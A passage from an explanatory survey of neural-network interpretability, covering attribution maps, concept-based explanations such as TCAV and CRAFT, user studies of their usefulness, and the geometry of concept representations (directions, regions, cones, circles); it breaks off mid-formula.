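Attribution maps helped with the first two pairs. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations of a late layer, worked best for huskies and wolves, with a utility of 1.34. Plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad worked best for leaves, with a utility of 1.13. For the foxes, none of the six methods gave better results than no explanation.

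Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of how useful the maps were was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps' complexity did not explain the result. Apparently a lack of faithfulness didn't either, since the maps that did best on a standard faithfulness test were no more useful than the others and, if anything, slightly less. A person can easily see the difference when a map highlights snow for one animal and grass for another. But if it highlights the ears of both foxes, the person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their being pointed or round, narrow or broad. Colin and colleagues concluded that such cases require information about "what" the network responds to, which attribution maps lack.

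That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways. If the missing "what" was indeed the problem with the foxes, concept explanations should help with them.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues ran this test on the same three pairs of classes. CRAFT automatically finds concepts in a network's activations, presents each one as a set of image fragments, and maps where it occurs in a given picture. The researchers also tested CRAFT without these maps, as well as ACE, an earlier method of finding concepts automatically.

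| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With the huskies and wolves, people using CRAFT predicted 97 percent of the network's decisions after the second round of learning, compared with 66 percent for people without explanations. Concepts alone were only slightly better than the best attribution map, and most of the gain came from combining the two. With the leaves, CRAFT and the best maps differed very little.

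The prediction failed for the foxes, where all three concept explanations scored below 1 and below every attribution map. Concepts therefore helped most with a bias that people could already discover from maps, and did not help in the case that had motivated them. CRAFT may not have found the property that mattered, people may not have been able to see it in the fragments, or the network's errors may not have followed any pattern that a person could learn from 15 pictures.

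In the doctoral thesis that includes this research, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also responds to the failure of attribution maps by changing how networks are trained. A network may use strategies so unlike human ones that no explanation of them will make much sense to people. Fel therefore trained networks to base their decisions on the parts of a picture that people consider important, and found that they became both more accurate and more human-like.

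### When concept explanations do worse than guessing

Concepts did much worse in another experiment. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two kinds of animal built from eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, so that participants would know nothing about them beforehand. The position of the legs distinguished the two. They also made color and block shape correlate with the class, and confirmed that the network's output depended on both by changing one attribute at a time. Background color and body posture had no consistent effect.

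Participants had to decide whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second saw automatically found concepts, each represented by pictures with highlighted regions. A third saw series of pictures that changed gradually as the network's output moved from one class to the other.

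People who saw the grid answered 80.8 percent correctly and those who saw the gradual changes answered 84.5 percent correctly, which was not a significant difference. Those who saw concepts answered only 32.2 percent correctly, where guessing would have given 50. Only 19 percent of them recognised that the background was irrelevant, compared with 96 percent of those who saw the grid.

The participants' comments explain part of this. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted separately, but in one person's words, "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Color, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels does not distinguish between them. In effect, this concept explanation gave people another map of where to look. The five concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output, between 0.21 and 0.34.

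A defender of concepts can fairly reply that a method like TCAV would have tested "color" by name and reported a score for it, so the result counts only against concepts shown as highlighted regions without names. But the result does refute the idea that people will understand a network better simply because the explanation consists of concepts. It also sets a standard that few studies have applied, that an explanation should be better than looking at a well-organised set of the network's inputs and outputs.

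### Inputs that already have a meaning

The claim that people can't reason with input features is most convincing for pixels. In a table about loan applicants, the input features are columns such as income and credit score, which an applicant can reason with easily. Words also carry concepts, so a person who sees that a model's answer depended on the phrase "only dish" learns something meaningful without searching activation space.

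Photographs are less of an exception than they seem, because people who look at a map see regions rather than single pixels. If a patch of snow is bright on the map and the wolf beside it is dark, the map conveys the concept "snow" without naming it. A highlighted region conveys a concept more clearly when it has one likely property, as the snow does, than when it has several, as a zebra's striped flank does.

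The same problem occurs with text. Suppose a model classifies the review "Great, another three-hour delay" as negative, and the map highlights "Great". The reader knows what the word means but not whether the model treated it as sarcasm, reacted only to its position, or counted it as weak praise that "delay" outweighed. The sarcasm depends on the contrast between "Great" and the rest of the review, which a list of scores for individual words can't show.

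People can also read an input feature without understanding its effect. Hewitt and colleagues mention prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes a language model's response. An attribution method could correctly identify the word without explaining why it mattered.

For text and tables, the argument for concepts needs a weaker premise. Input features are often meaningful, but knowing which ones mattered doesn't always show which of their properties the network used. This is a reason to use concepts alongside attributions, but not to expect concepts to be more informative for every question. Someone checking whether a model used the relevant clause of a contract, for example, needs to know which parts of the text affected the output.

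### Whether networks use the concepts that people use

An explanation in familiar terms is useful only if the network uses the properties those terms refer to. In one of the more encouraging cases, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Different signs are typical of different grades.

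For grade 4, the signs that doctors consider relevant had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, however, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. This was consistent with the network often misclassifying grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

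No attribution map could have expressed that advice so directly, because the advice concerns a medical sign and a whole class of patients rather than a region of one photograph. When premise 3 holds, as it does in this case, an expert and an engineer can discuss a network's mistake in the expert's own vocabulary. However, the case involves only one network and one doctor, and the researchers did not report whether giving the sign less weight would have corrected the errors.

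Ramaswamy and colleagues give a reason to doubt this argument. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower, it should recognise toilets and showers at least as well as it recognises bathrooms. They tested this by training linear classifiers to predict labelled concepts from a network's activations. They adjusted the scores for how common each concept or class was, with a maximum of 100 percent. The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain.

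The score for "bathroom" itself was 43.3 percent. The five concepts with the greatest weight in its explanation all scored lower: 39.9 percent for "toilet", 18.8 for "shower", 12.6 for "countertop", 11.1 for "bathtub" and 9.6 for "screen door". The gap was even wider on a dataset of birds, where the median score was 2.3 percent for concepts, such as parts and colors, and 65.9 percent for species.

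Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which they treat as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. The condition may be too strict, because several unreliable signs can together support a reliable decision. A network that often misses toilets, showers and bathtubs could still recognize most bathrooms if it usually detects at least one of the three. But a concept that can hardly be read from the activations is unlikely to be the main reason for an accurate prediction.

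### Concepts for which people have no word

A network may also use properties for which people have no concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two overlapping circles, M for what the machine represents and H for what people represent. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts that both have, H − M those that only people have, and M − H those that only the machine has. They argue that most interpretability research has searched the overlap and tried to force everything else into it.

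Games offer the clearest examples. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won the game, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern that people had no concept for.

Schut and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. They searched its activations for directions associated with plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. They kept only the directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI system choose better moves. They then selected chess positions in which each concept was especially prominent.

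In the study, four of the world's best grandmasters first tried to find the best continuation in a set of positions. Then they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the variations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that involved the same concepts. No one named or defined the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before learning | Correct after learning | Positions in each test |
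|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but only by five, three, two and one positions. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's moves, and the positions in the final test may have been easier or harder than those in the first. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Some players mentioned that move in their notes but played another, so the scores may also underestimate what they had learned.

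The players' comments help show what they were learning. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by playing on both sides of the board. In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". This player solved none of the four positions for the concept at first, and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues found that the concept was related to two familiar ones, space and recapturing pieces. They report that AlphaZero's ideas often combined known concepts in ways that break the usual rules of good play, so it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned new concepts or new situations in which to use old ones.

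The study supports the objection that people may have no words for a network's reasons, but it also supports a reply. People can learn a concept from examples before anyone has named it, just as children learn what a dog is. Concepts can then still explain the network, but the explanation has to teach them, and its success depends heavily on the audience. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because the new ideas were likely to be just within their reach, whereas most people could not have learned anything from the same positions.

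Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. In one experiment, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents this word. They used pairs of responses that Gemma had scored high and low, so that the word would mean "good" as Gemma scores it. When they asked for a response that was extremely good in this sense, the model produced effusive text in rich language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, as if the request were dangerous. Gemma gave the first kind of response an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

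Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions in ordinary language may be able to express almost anything, but they consider relying on them impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time they mentioned a house, and they could not form words like "houseboat". Their experiment is only a first step towards a vocabulary of new words. The new word made Gemma's preferences easier to explore, but people still had to read the responses and describe those preferences in ordinary English.

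### Familiar names that hide a mismatch

A concept that seems familiar can be more misleading than one with no name. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value closely tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues consider the name reasonable but warn that the unit probably differs from what people call sentiment in systematic ways that the name makes easy to overlook. They suggest writing "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it is a machine concept that overlaps with a human one.

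Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they derived a "CEO" direction from pictures of chief executives. When they used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three most similar were all pinstripes. The direction apparently reflected the clothes in the original pictures at least as much as the job. Sorting pictures this way is a useful check because it shows what else a direction responds to besides the concept it is named after.

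Automatic methods find concepts without naming them in advance, but people usually name them later. Fel and colleagues show a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as "shovel". CRAFT identified two influential concepts, which the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". They think that many training pictures of shovels show people in ski pants clearing snow, and that the network mistook the spacesuit for ski pants. This is a much better hypothesis than a heatmap over the astronaut's legs would have suggested, but it remains uncertain because "ski pants" is what people see in a set of image fragments, and the network may respond to any thick, pale, wrinkled fabric.

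Researchers have tested whether people find such concepts coherent. Fel and colleagues showed participants five fragments, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70 percent of the time and laypeople 61 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. When CRAFT divided the concepts into narrower ones, these rates rose to 75 and 67 percent, although only the improvement for laypeople was statistically significant. *ConEx* (2026) describes a study in which 58 participants name each concept in one or two words so that the researchers can measure how similar the names are. Both tests measure agreement among people, who could all call a concept "ski pants" even if the network were responding to something else.

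Comparing how concepts relate to each other may reveal a mismatch that their names don't show. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to increase whenever the other decreases. But someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth gets closer to both poles at once. The two concepts then seem to contradict each other until the traveller adds a third, depth.

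To detect this in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of two named concepts, r and l, with an unnamed direction j that an automatic method has found. They measure how similar each pair of directions is, giving more weight to differences that affect the network's decision. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(similarity of r and l) ≠ sign(similarity of r and j × similarity of l and j)

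In the traveller's case, the distances to the two poles are negatively related to each other. Each is also negatively related to depth, so the product of those two relationships is positive. Because this sign differs from the negative relationship between the distances, the named concepts leave out something that matters to the decision.

In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one, this measure was significantly higher for the round Earth. An ordinary comparison of directions, which ignores their effect on the decision, did not distinguish between the two. Parisini and colleagues also report frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept to a model changed how the model represented the other concepts and brought them closer to the network's representation. In those tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they had left out. With a new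 network, the measure could show that their vocabulary was incomplete, but they would still have to work out what the unnamed direction meant.

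## What form a concept takes inside a network

Parisini and colleagues represent each concept by a direction in activation space, as Kim and colleagues do in TCAV. Most methods make the same assumption, because directions are easy to compute with and often work. But a network could represent a concept in other ways, and a search for a direction may then give a misleading answer. For an activation h, the main candidates are these:

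- **One neuron.** The strength of the concept is a single number in the list, h_i.
- **One direction.** The strength of the concept is the dot product w · h for some fixed list of numbers w.
- **A region.** The concept is present when h lies in a certain part of activation space, which may consist of several separate clusters.
- **A cone.** The concept has several directions d₁, …, d_k and contributes a₁d₁ + … + a_k d_k to the activation, where none of the amounts a is negative.
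- **A curve or surface.** Each value of the concept, such as each day of the week, has its own point on a curved shape.

### From one neuron to one direction

Researchers began with single neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the units of older language models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the models to do so.

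Reading a concept from a single neuron's value fails when a network spreads the concept over two neurons. Suppose the concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both have a dot product of 5 with it, so they represent the concept equally strongly, but the first neuron's value is 3 in one case and 5 in the other. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes their values even harder to interpret.

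The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, so a single counterexample refutes it. Because the weak version covers only some concepts, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover.

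Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the hypothesis for one concept at a time, in a particular model, layer and dataset. A concept has a linear representation there if some weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant, predicts the concept with error below a chosen threshold.

Whether researchers find a concept in a network can depend on how they define it. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activation values, could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but could tell "my" stones from "your" stones 99 percent of the time. Since the players take turns, a black stone is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. Someone who had tested only color might have concluded that the model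 had no linear representation of the board.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers used "linear" in three senses:

- **Parallel differences.** The step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
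- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to an activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved that these are related in the final layer of a language model. Let λ be the final activation for a text, and let γ(y) be the list of numbers that the model stores for a candidate word y. The model's score for the word is λ · γ(y), so the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

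λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two stored lists acts as a linear probe for gender. If the difference between "woman" and "man" is parallel to it, the same direction can be used to detect gender in both pairs.

The direction used to read a concept may be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose the difference for gender is (1, 0) and the difference for language, from English to French, is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log odds of both a feminine word and a French word by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Changing gender alone requires adding a vector such as (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the gender difference and 0 with the language difference. This steering vector is 45 degrees from the probe, (1, 0).

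A trained probe may also pick up concepts that correlate with the one it should detect. Park and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which French texts are more often about men. A probe for French could respond partly to gender, whereas the difference between a French word and its English translation would not reflect that correlation.

A probe can succeed even when the network does not use the information the probe detects. *Line of Sight* (2025), which examines language models that also process images, notes that probes often find properties with no causal effect on the model, so it tests directions by steering. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation forms from the claim that later layers use it.

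### Directions depend on how one measures angles

The 45-degree angle in the example is partly a result of how we write down the network. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the matrix that cancels A out of their dot products, the model's scores and predictions stay the same. But with a suitable A, the gender difference stays at (1, 0), the language difference becomes (0, 1), and the steering vector becomes (1, 0). Gender and language are then at right angles, and the probe and the steering vector coincide. As Park and colleagues point out, training depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer either version.

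They suggest choosing the version in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. This amounts to replacing the ordinary dot product of two word differences a and b with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is a table of how the numbers in the stored word lists vary together across the vocabulary. Under this "causal inner product", reading and changing a concept use the same direction. The formula is one choice among several that meet their requirement.

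Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, using 27 concepts such as male/female, French/Spanish and country/capital. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they shifted the activation for "Long live the" in the male-to-female direction, "queen" became the most likely next word, and with larger shifts "king" dropped out of the top five.

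These results support the existence of shared directions, but the right angles are weaker evidence because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. It makes the same objection to a later paper by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. That paper extends the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and represents sets of categories as shapes with a corner for each category.

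The theorems also apply only to the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the point about angles in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form changes the two in different ways, so comparing them requires an additional assumption about how to measure angles.

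Whether the angle between two concepts is meaningful also depends on where in the network it is measured. An attention block compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, by their dot product. Doubling the first number in every query and halving the first number in every key leaves the dot products unchanged but alters the angles between queries. Whether two concepts are "nearly perpendicular" in the queries therefore depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network has. This rescaling does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles measured there.

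### Concepts scattered over several clusters

A network can distinguish a concept perfectly without having a direction for it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a classifier that has four classes: zebras, tigers, lions and cows. The last step of such a classifier needs flat boundaries between the classes, but nothing in its training requires a flat boundary between striped and plain animals. In two dimensions, for example, the activations could gather around these points:

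| | Striped | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| First class | zebra (3, 1) | lion (1, 1) |
| Second class | tiger (1, 3) | cow (3, 3) |

A straight line can cut off any one corner of this square, so the classifier can recognise every class. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The two striped points average to (2, 2), and so do the two plain ones, so any weighted sum of a point's two coordinates has the same average for both groups.

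Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region. They start from examples with and without the concept and compute a density at each point h:

density(h) = average similarity of h to the examples with the concept − average similarity of h to the examples without it

The similarity shrinks with distance, so the density is positive near the zebras and tigers and negative near the lions and cows. In practice, a support vector classifier, a standard method that can draw curved boundaries, separates the positive and negative regions. TCAR, the counterpart to the TCAV score, is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the positive region.

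Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with directions in networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. Regions identified concepts in new examples much more accurately than directions did, especially in later layers. They also computed the correlation between each method's scores and the share of a class's examples that people had labelled with the concept, where 1 would be a perfect match.

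| Network | Regions (TCAR) | Directions (TCAV) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The gain in accuracy is good evidence that some concepts don't fit a single direction. The correlations are less informative because TCAR and TCAV measure different things. TCAR measures how often a concept is present in a class, which the labels also record, while TCAV measures whether a step towards the concept would raise the class score. A network could accurately represent every crow's wing color without using it to recognise crows, and TCAR would still be high.

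Some concepts may not form clear clusters. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared the final-layer activations for pairs of text types in two language models. It divided the typical distance between texts of different types by the typical distance between texts of the same type, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. In OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare, 1.36 for two branches of computer science, and 1.01 for hateful and other tweets about an election.

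Even human annotators often disagree about what counts as hate speech. A ratio near 1 shows that hatefulness is not among the main things that determine where these tweets lie in activation space. The model may still represent hatefulness, because the measure combines all 2,880 dimensions and a difference confined to one direction would barely affect it.

### Cones

A concept might also come in several kinds, each with its own direction. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) notes that one human concept may correspond to more than one direction in a language model's residual stream. If the kinds can occur together in any non-negative amounts, the possible combinations form a cone. For example, combining the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) this way gives every point whose coordinates are both zero or more, which is a quarter of the plane.

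Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, apply the same definition to whole sets of concepts. They show that two different approaches produce cones. One trains a network to predict human-labelled concepts, and the other trains a sparse autoencoder to learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations without labels. Both combine their directions only in amounts of zero or more. The researchers can then check whether the labelled concepts lie inside the cone of the learned dictionary. A labelled concept may lie there even when no single direction matches it, because several directions together can produce it.

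This is evidence about the methods, which themselves require the amounts to be non-negative, and it doesn't establish that any single concept forms a cone inside a network. A cone can cover a range of directions, but it can't leave out the directions between any two it contains, as the square of animals shows. If a cone contains two points, it also contains every positive multiple of their sum. The zebra and tiger points add up to (4, 4), so the smallest cone containing both also contains the lion point (1, 1) and the cow point (3, 3).

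### Days on a circle

The days of the week are hard to place along one direction because Sunday comes just before Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On an ideal circle, day number n has two coordinates:

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

If Monday is day 0, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday and about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the second coordinate is needed to distinguish those two days. The circle lies in a plane, so two dot products are enough to read both coordinates. The representation is linear in that sense, but it uses two directions instead of one.

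A two-dimensional representation could simply contain two separate concepts. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. They expect the latitude and longitude of places to split into independent parts, and breeds of dog to split into parts that never occur together. Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, so they measure how nearly a representation can be split.

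Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day, which is strong evidence that the plane carries the information about the day. GPT-2 also had the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, one more than expected from guessing, so having the circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

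It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

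They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a separate early-to-late direction, outside the circle's plane, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model apparently represents the time of day outside that plane.

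Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations between the two days on the circle either. The activation moved in a straight line from one day towards the centre, rather than around the edge towards the other day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, partly because small changes to the activation near a day have little effect on later layers, while changes between days have a large effect. They acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand what such insensitive areas indicate.

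Days may be an unusually favourable case for separate states because there are only seven. Numbers have many more neighbouring values. In October 2025, Anthropic described a curved representation of character counts in one of its Claude models, and Lee and colleagues list a spiral that several language models use for numbers in two-digit addition. They also list a set of nested shells in older recurrent networks that corresponds to the position of a word piece in a sequence. The weekday experiments suggest checking, for each of these, whether the points in between occur in ordinary use and whether moving through them changes the output gradually.

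### Only the strongest activations are reliable

Even when a concept has a useful direction, the dot product may be a poor guide at most places in a picture or text. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined transformers' activations for individual image patches and word pieces. They used labels showing where each concept occurred, such as which patches showed a car, and compared the concept's dot products at those places with those in pictures or texts that didn't contain it.

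Scores for patches containing a concept overlapped heavily with scores for background patches. In a dataset of household scenes and materials, only about 40 percent of the patches with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the background, even in the best layer. Yet most pictures that contained a concept had at least one patch above that level. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the scores for "animal" and "person" were both fairly high over the dog, but only "animal" had any extremely high scores.

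Goldberg and colleagues call these extreme cases SuperActivators and used them alone to decide whether a picture or text contained a concept. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The results below are for a version of Llama that accepts images as well as text.

| Dataset | Strongest activations only | Best alternative method |
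|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The alternatives included averaging over all patches or word pieces and asking the model whether the concept was present. Results worsened when Goldberg and colleagues included more than the top 5 to 10 percent of activations from places with the concept.

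They explain the pattern by a feedback effect in attention. Suppose that part of an attention block responds to a concept and also adds more of it to the running total. If s_i is the concept's score at place i, the new score is

s_i + λ × (weighted average of all the scores s_j), with weights proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

where λ and γ are positive constants. Places with high scores give more weight to other high scores, so they gain more. Take 20 places, 18 with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and set both constants to 1. After one step the scores are about 0.15, 1.62 and 3.46. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.84, and the gap below them from 1 to 1.47. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the strongest scores eventually become similar to each other if this continues for long enough, but real networks have too few layers to reach that stage.

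The direction may be noisy, or the network may not need to record "car" on every patch of a car because a few patches are enough for the later layers. The labels mark where people see the car, which may not be where the network stores the information. In either case, a strong score somewhere in a photograph is fairly good evidence that the concept is present, but a moderate score on a particular patch is not.

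### What a search can miss

A method that looks for one direction will find a concept stored in one neuron, since a neuron is a special case of a direction. Searching neuron by neuron can miss a concept spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, because its effect on each one may be too small to notice.

When a concept consists of several clusters, a failed linear probe doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. In the square of animals, no linear probe could identify all the striped ones, although they are perfectly distinguishable from the unstriped ones. A curved boundary would separate them, but it gives no single vector to add to an activation, and the step that makes a lion more like a tiger differs from the step that makes a cow more like a zebra. A more flexible method can also draw boundaries that the network never uses.

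When a concept forms a cone of directions, a search can return a direction that seems to work but mixes different kinds of the concept. If a concept has two kinds, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a search that averages examples of both may return about (0.7, 0.7). This direction detects either kind at only 70 percent of its strength, and steering the network with it would add both kinds even if the analyst wanted only one.

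Linear probes can also identify concepts arranged in a circle without revealing the circle. A straight line can separate any corner of a seven-sided figure from the others, so seven separate probes could recognise the seven days perfectly. An analyst who used only these probes would not learn that the days were in order. Someone who fits a smooth curve through the same seven points can make the opposite mistake of assigning meaning to parts of the curve where the network's activations never fall.

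For concepts with a reliable tail, the choice of examples matters as much as the shape. Averaging the activations of every patch labelled "car" mixes a few strong signals with many that look like background. The resulting direction may be weaker than necessary, and scoring it on every patch will underestimate how well the network represents cars.

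## Finding a concept that one can name

An analyst who suspects that a network relies on stripes can name the concept and collect pictures of it, which makes the search much easier. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for such cases. The main risk is that a linear probe almost always produces a direction, even from two sets of pictures that do not differ meaningfully.

### From a set of pictures to a score

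The method has six steps:

1. The analyst collects pictures with the concept and pictures without it, such as 30 striped objects and 30 random photographs.
2. The network processes all the pictures, and a program records the activation a that each one produces at a chosen layer.
3. The program trains a linear probe. Training looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that w · a + b is positive for the pictures with the concept and negative for the others.
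4. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the list w scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, which consists of the points where w · a + b = 0.
5. For each photograph x of the class, the program computes the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a) · v, where h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activation into the class score.
6. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive.

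Suppose the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients of the zebra score for five zebra photographs are (2, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0.5, −1) and (1, 0). The directional derivatives are 0.4, 1.4, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.6. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

A small set of pictures can be enough to define a concept. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. They found that "arms" had more influence on the network's predictions for that class than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, in which images generated to show what the network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding one.

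The pictures without the concept also affect what the score means. If they are random photographs, the probe separates striped things from things in general. Kim and colleagues often used pictures of related concepts instead, such as dotted and meshed textures. The resulting direction, which they call a relative CAV, runs from those textures towards stripes, so the score concerns stripes as opposed to dots and meshes.

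A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

This difference of means requires no training. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of those with the concept, which gives a vector along the same line. Researchers who steer language models often use the difference of means too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) lists examples including contrastive activation addition (a standard steering method) and a well-known direction for a model's refusals.

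The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups. A logistic regression probe, a common linear probe, adjusts its weights to classify all the examples correctly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe can therefore separate the groups better, particularly when their centres poorly reflect how they differ.

### Sixty points in 4,096 dimensions

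In a space with many dimensions, a probe can separate almost any two small groups. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways of dividing N points into two labelled groups a flat boundary can achieve. In d dimensions, the number is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

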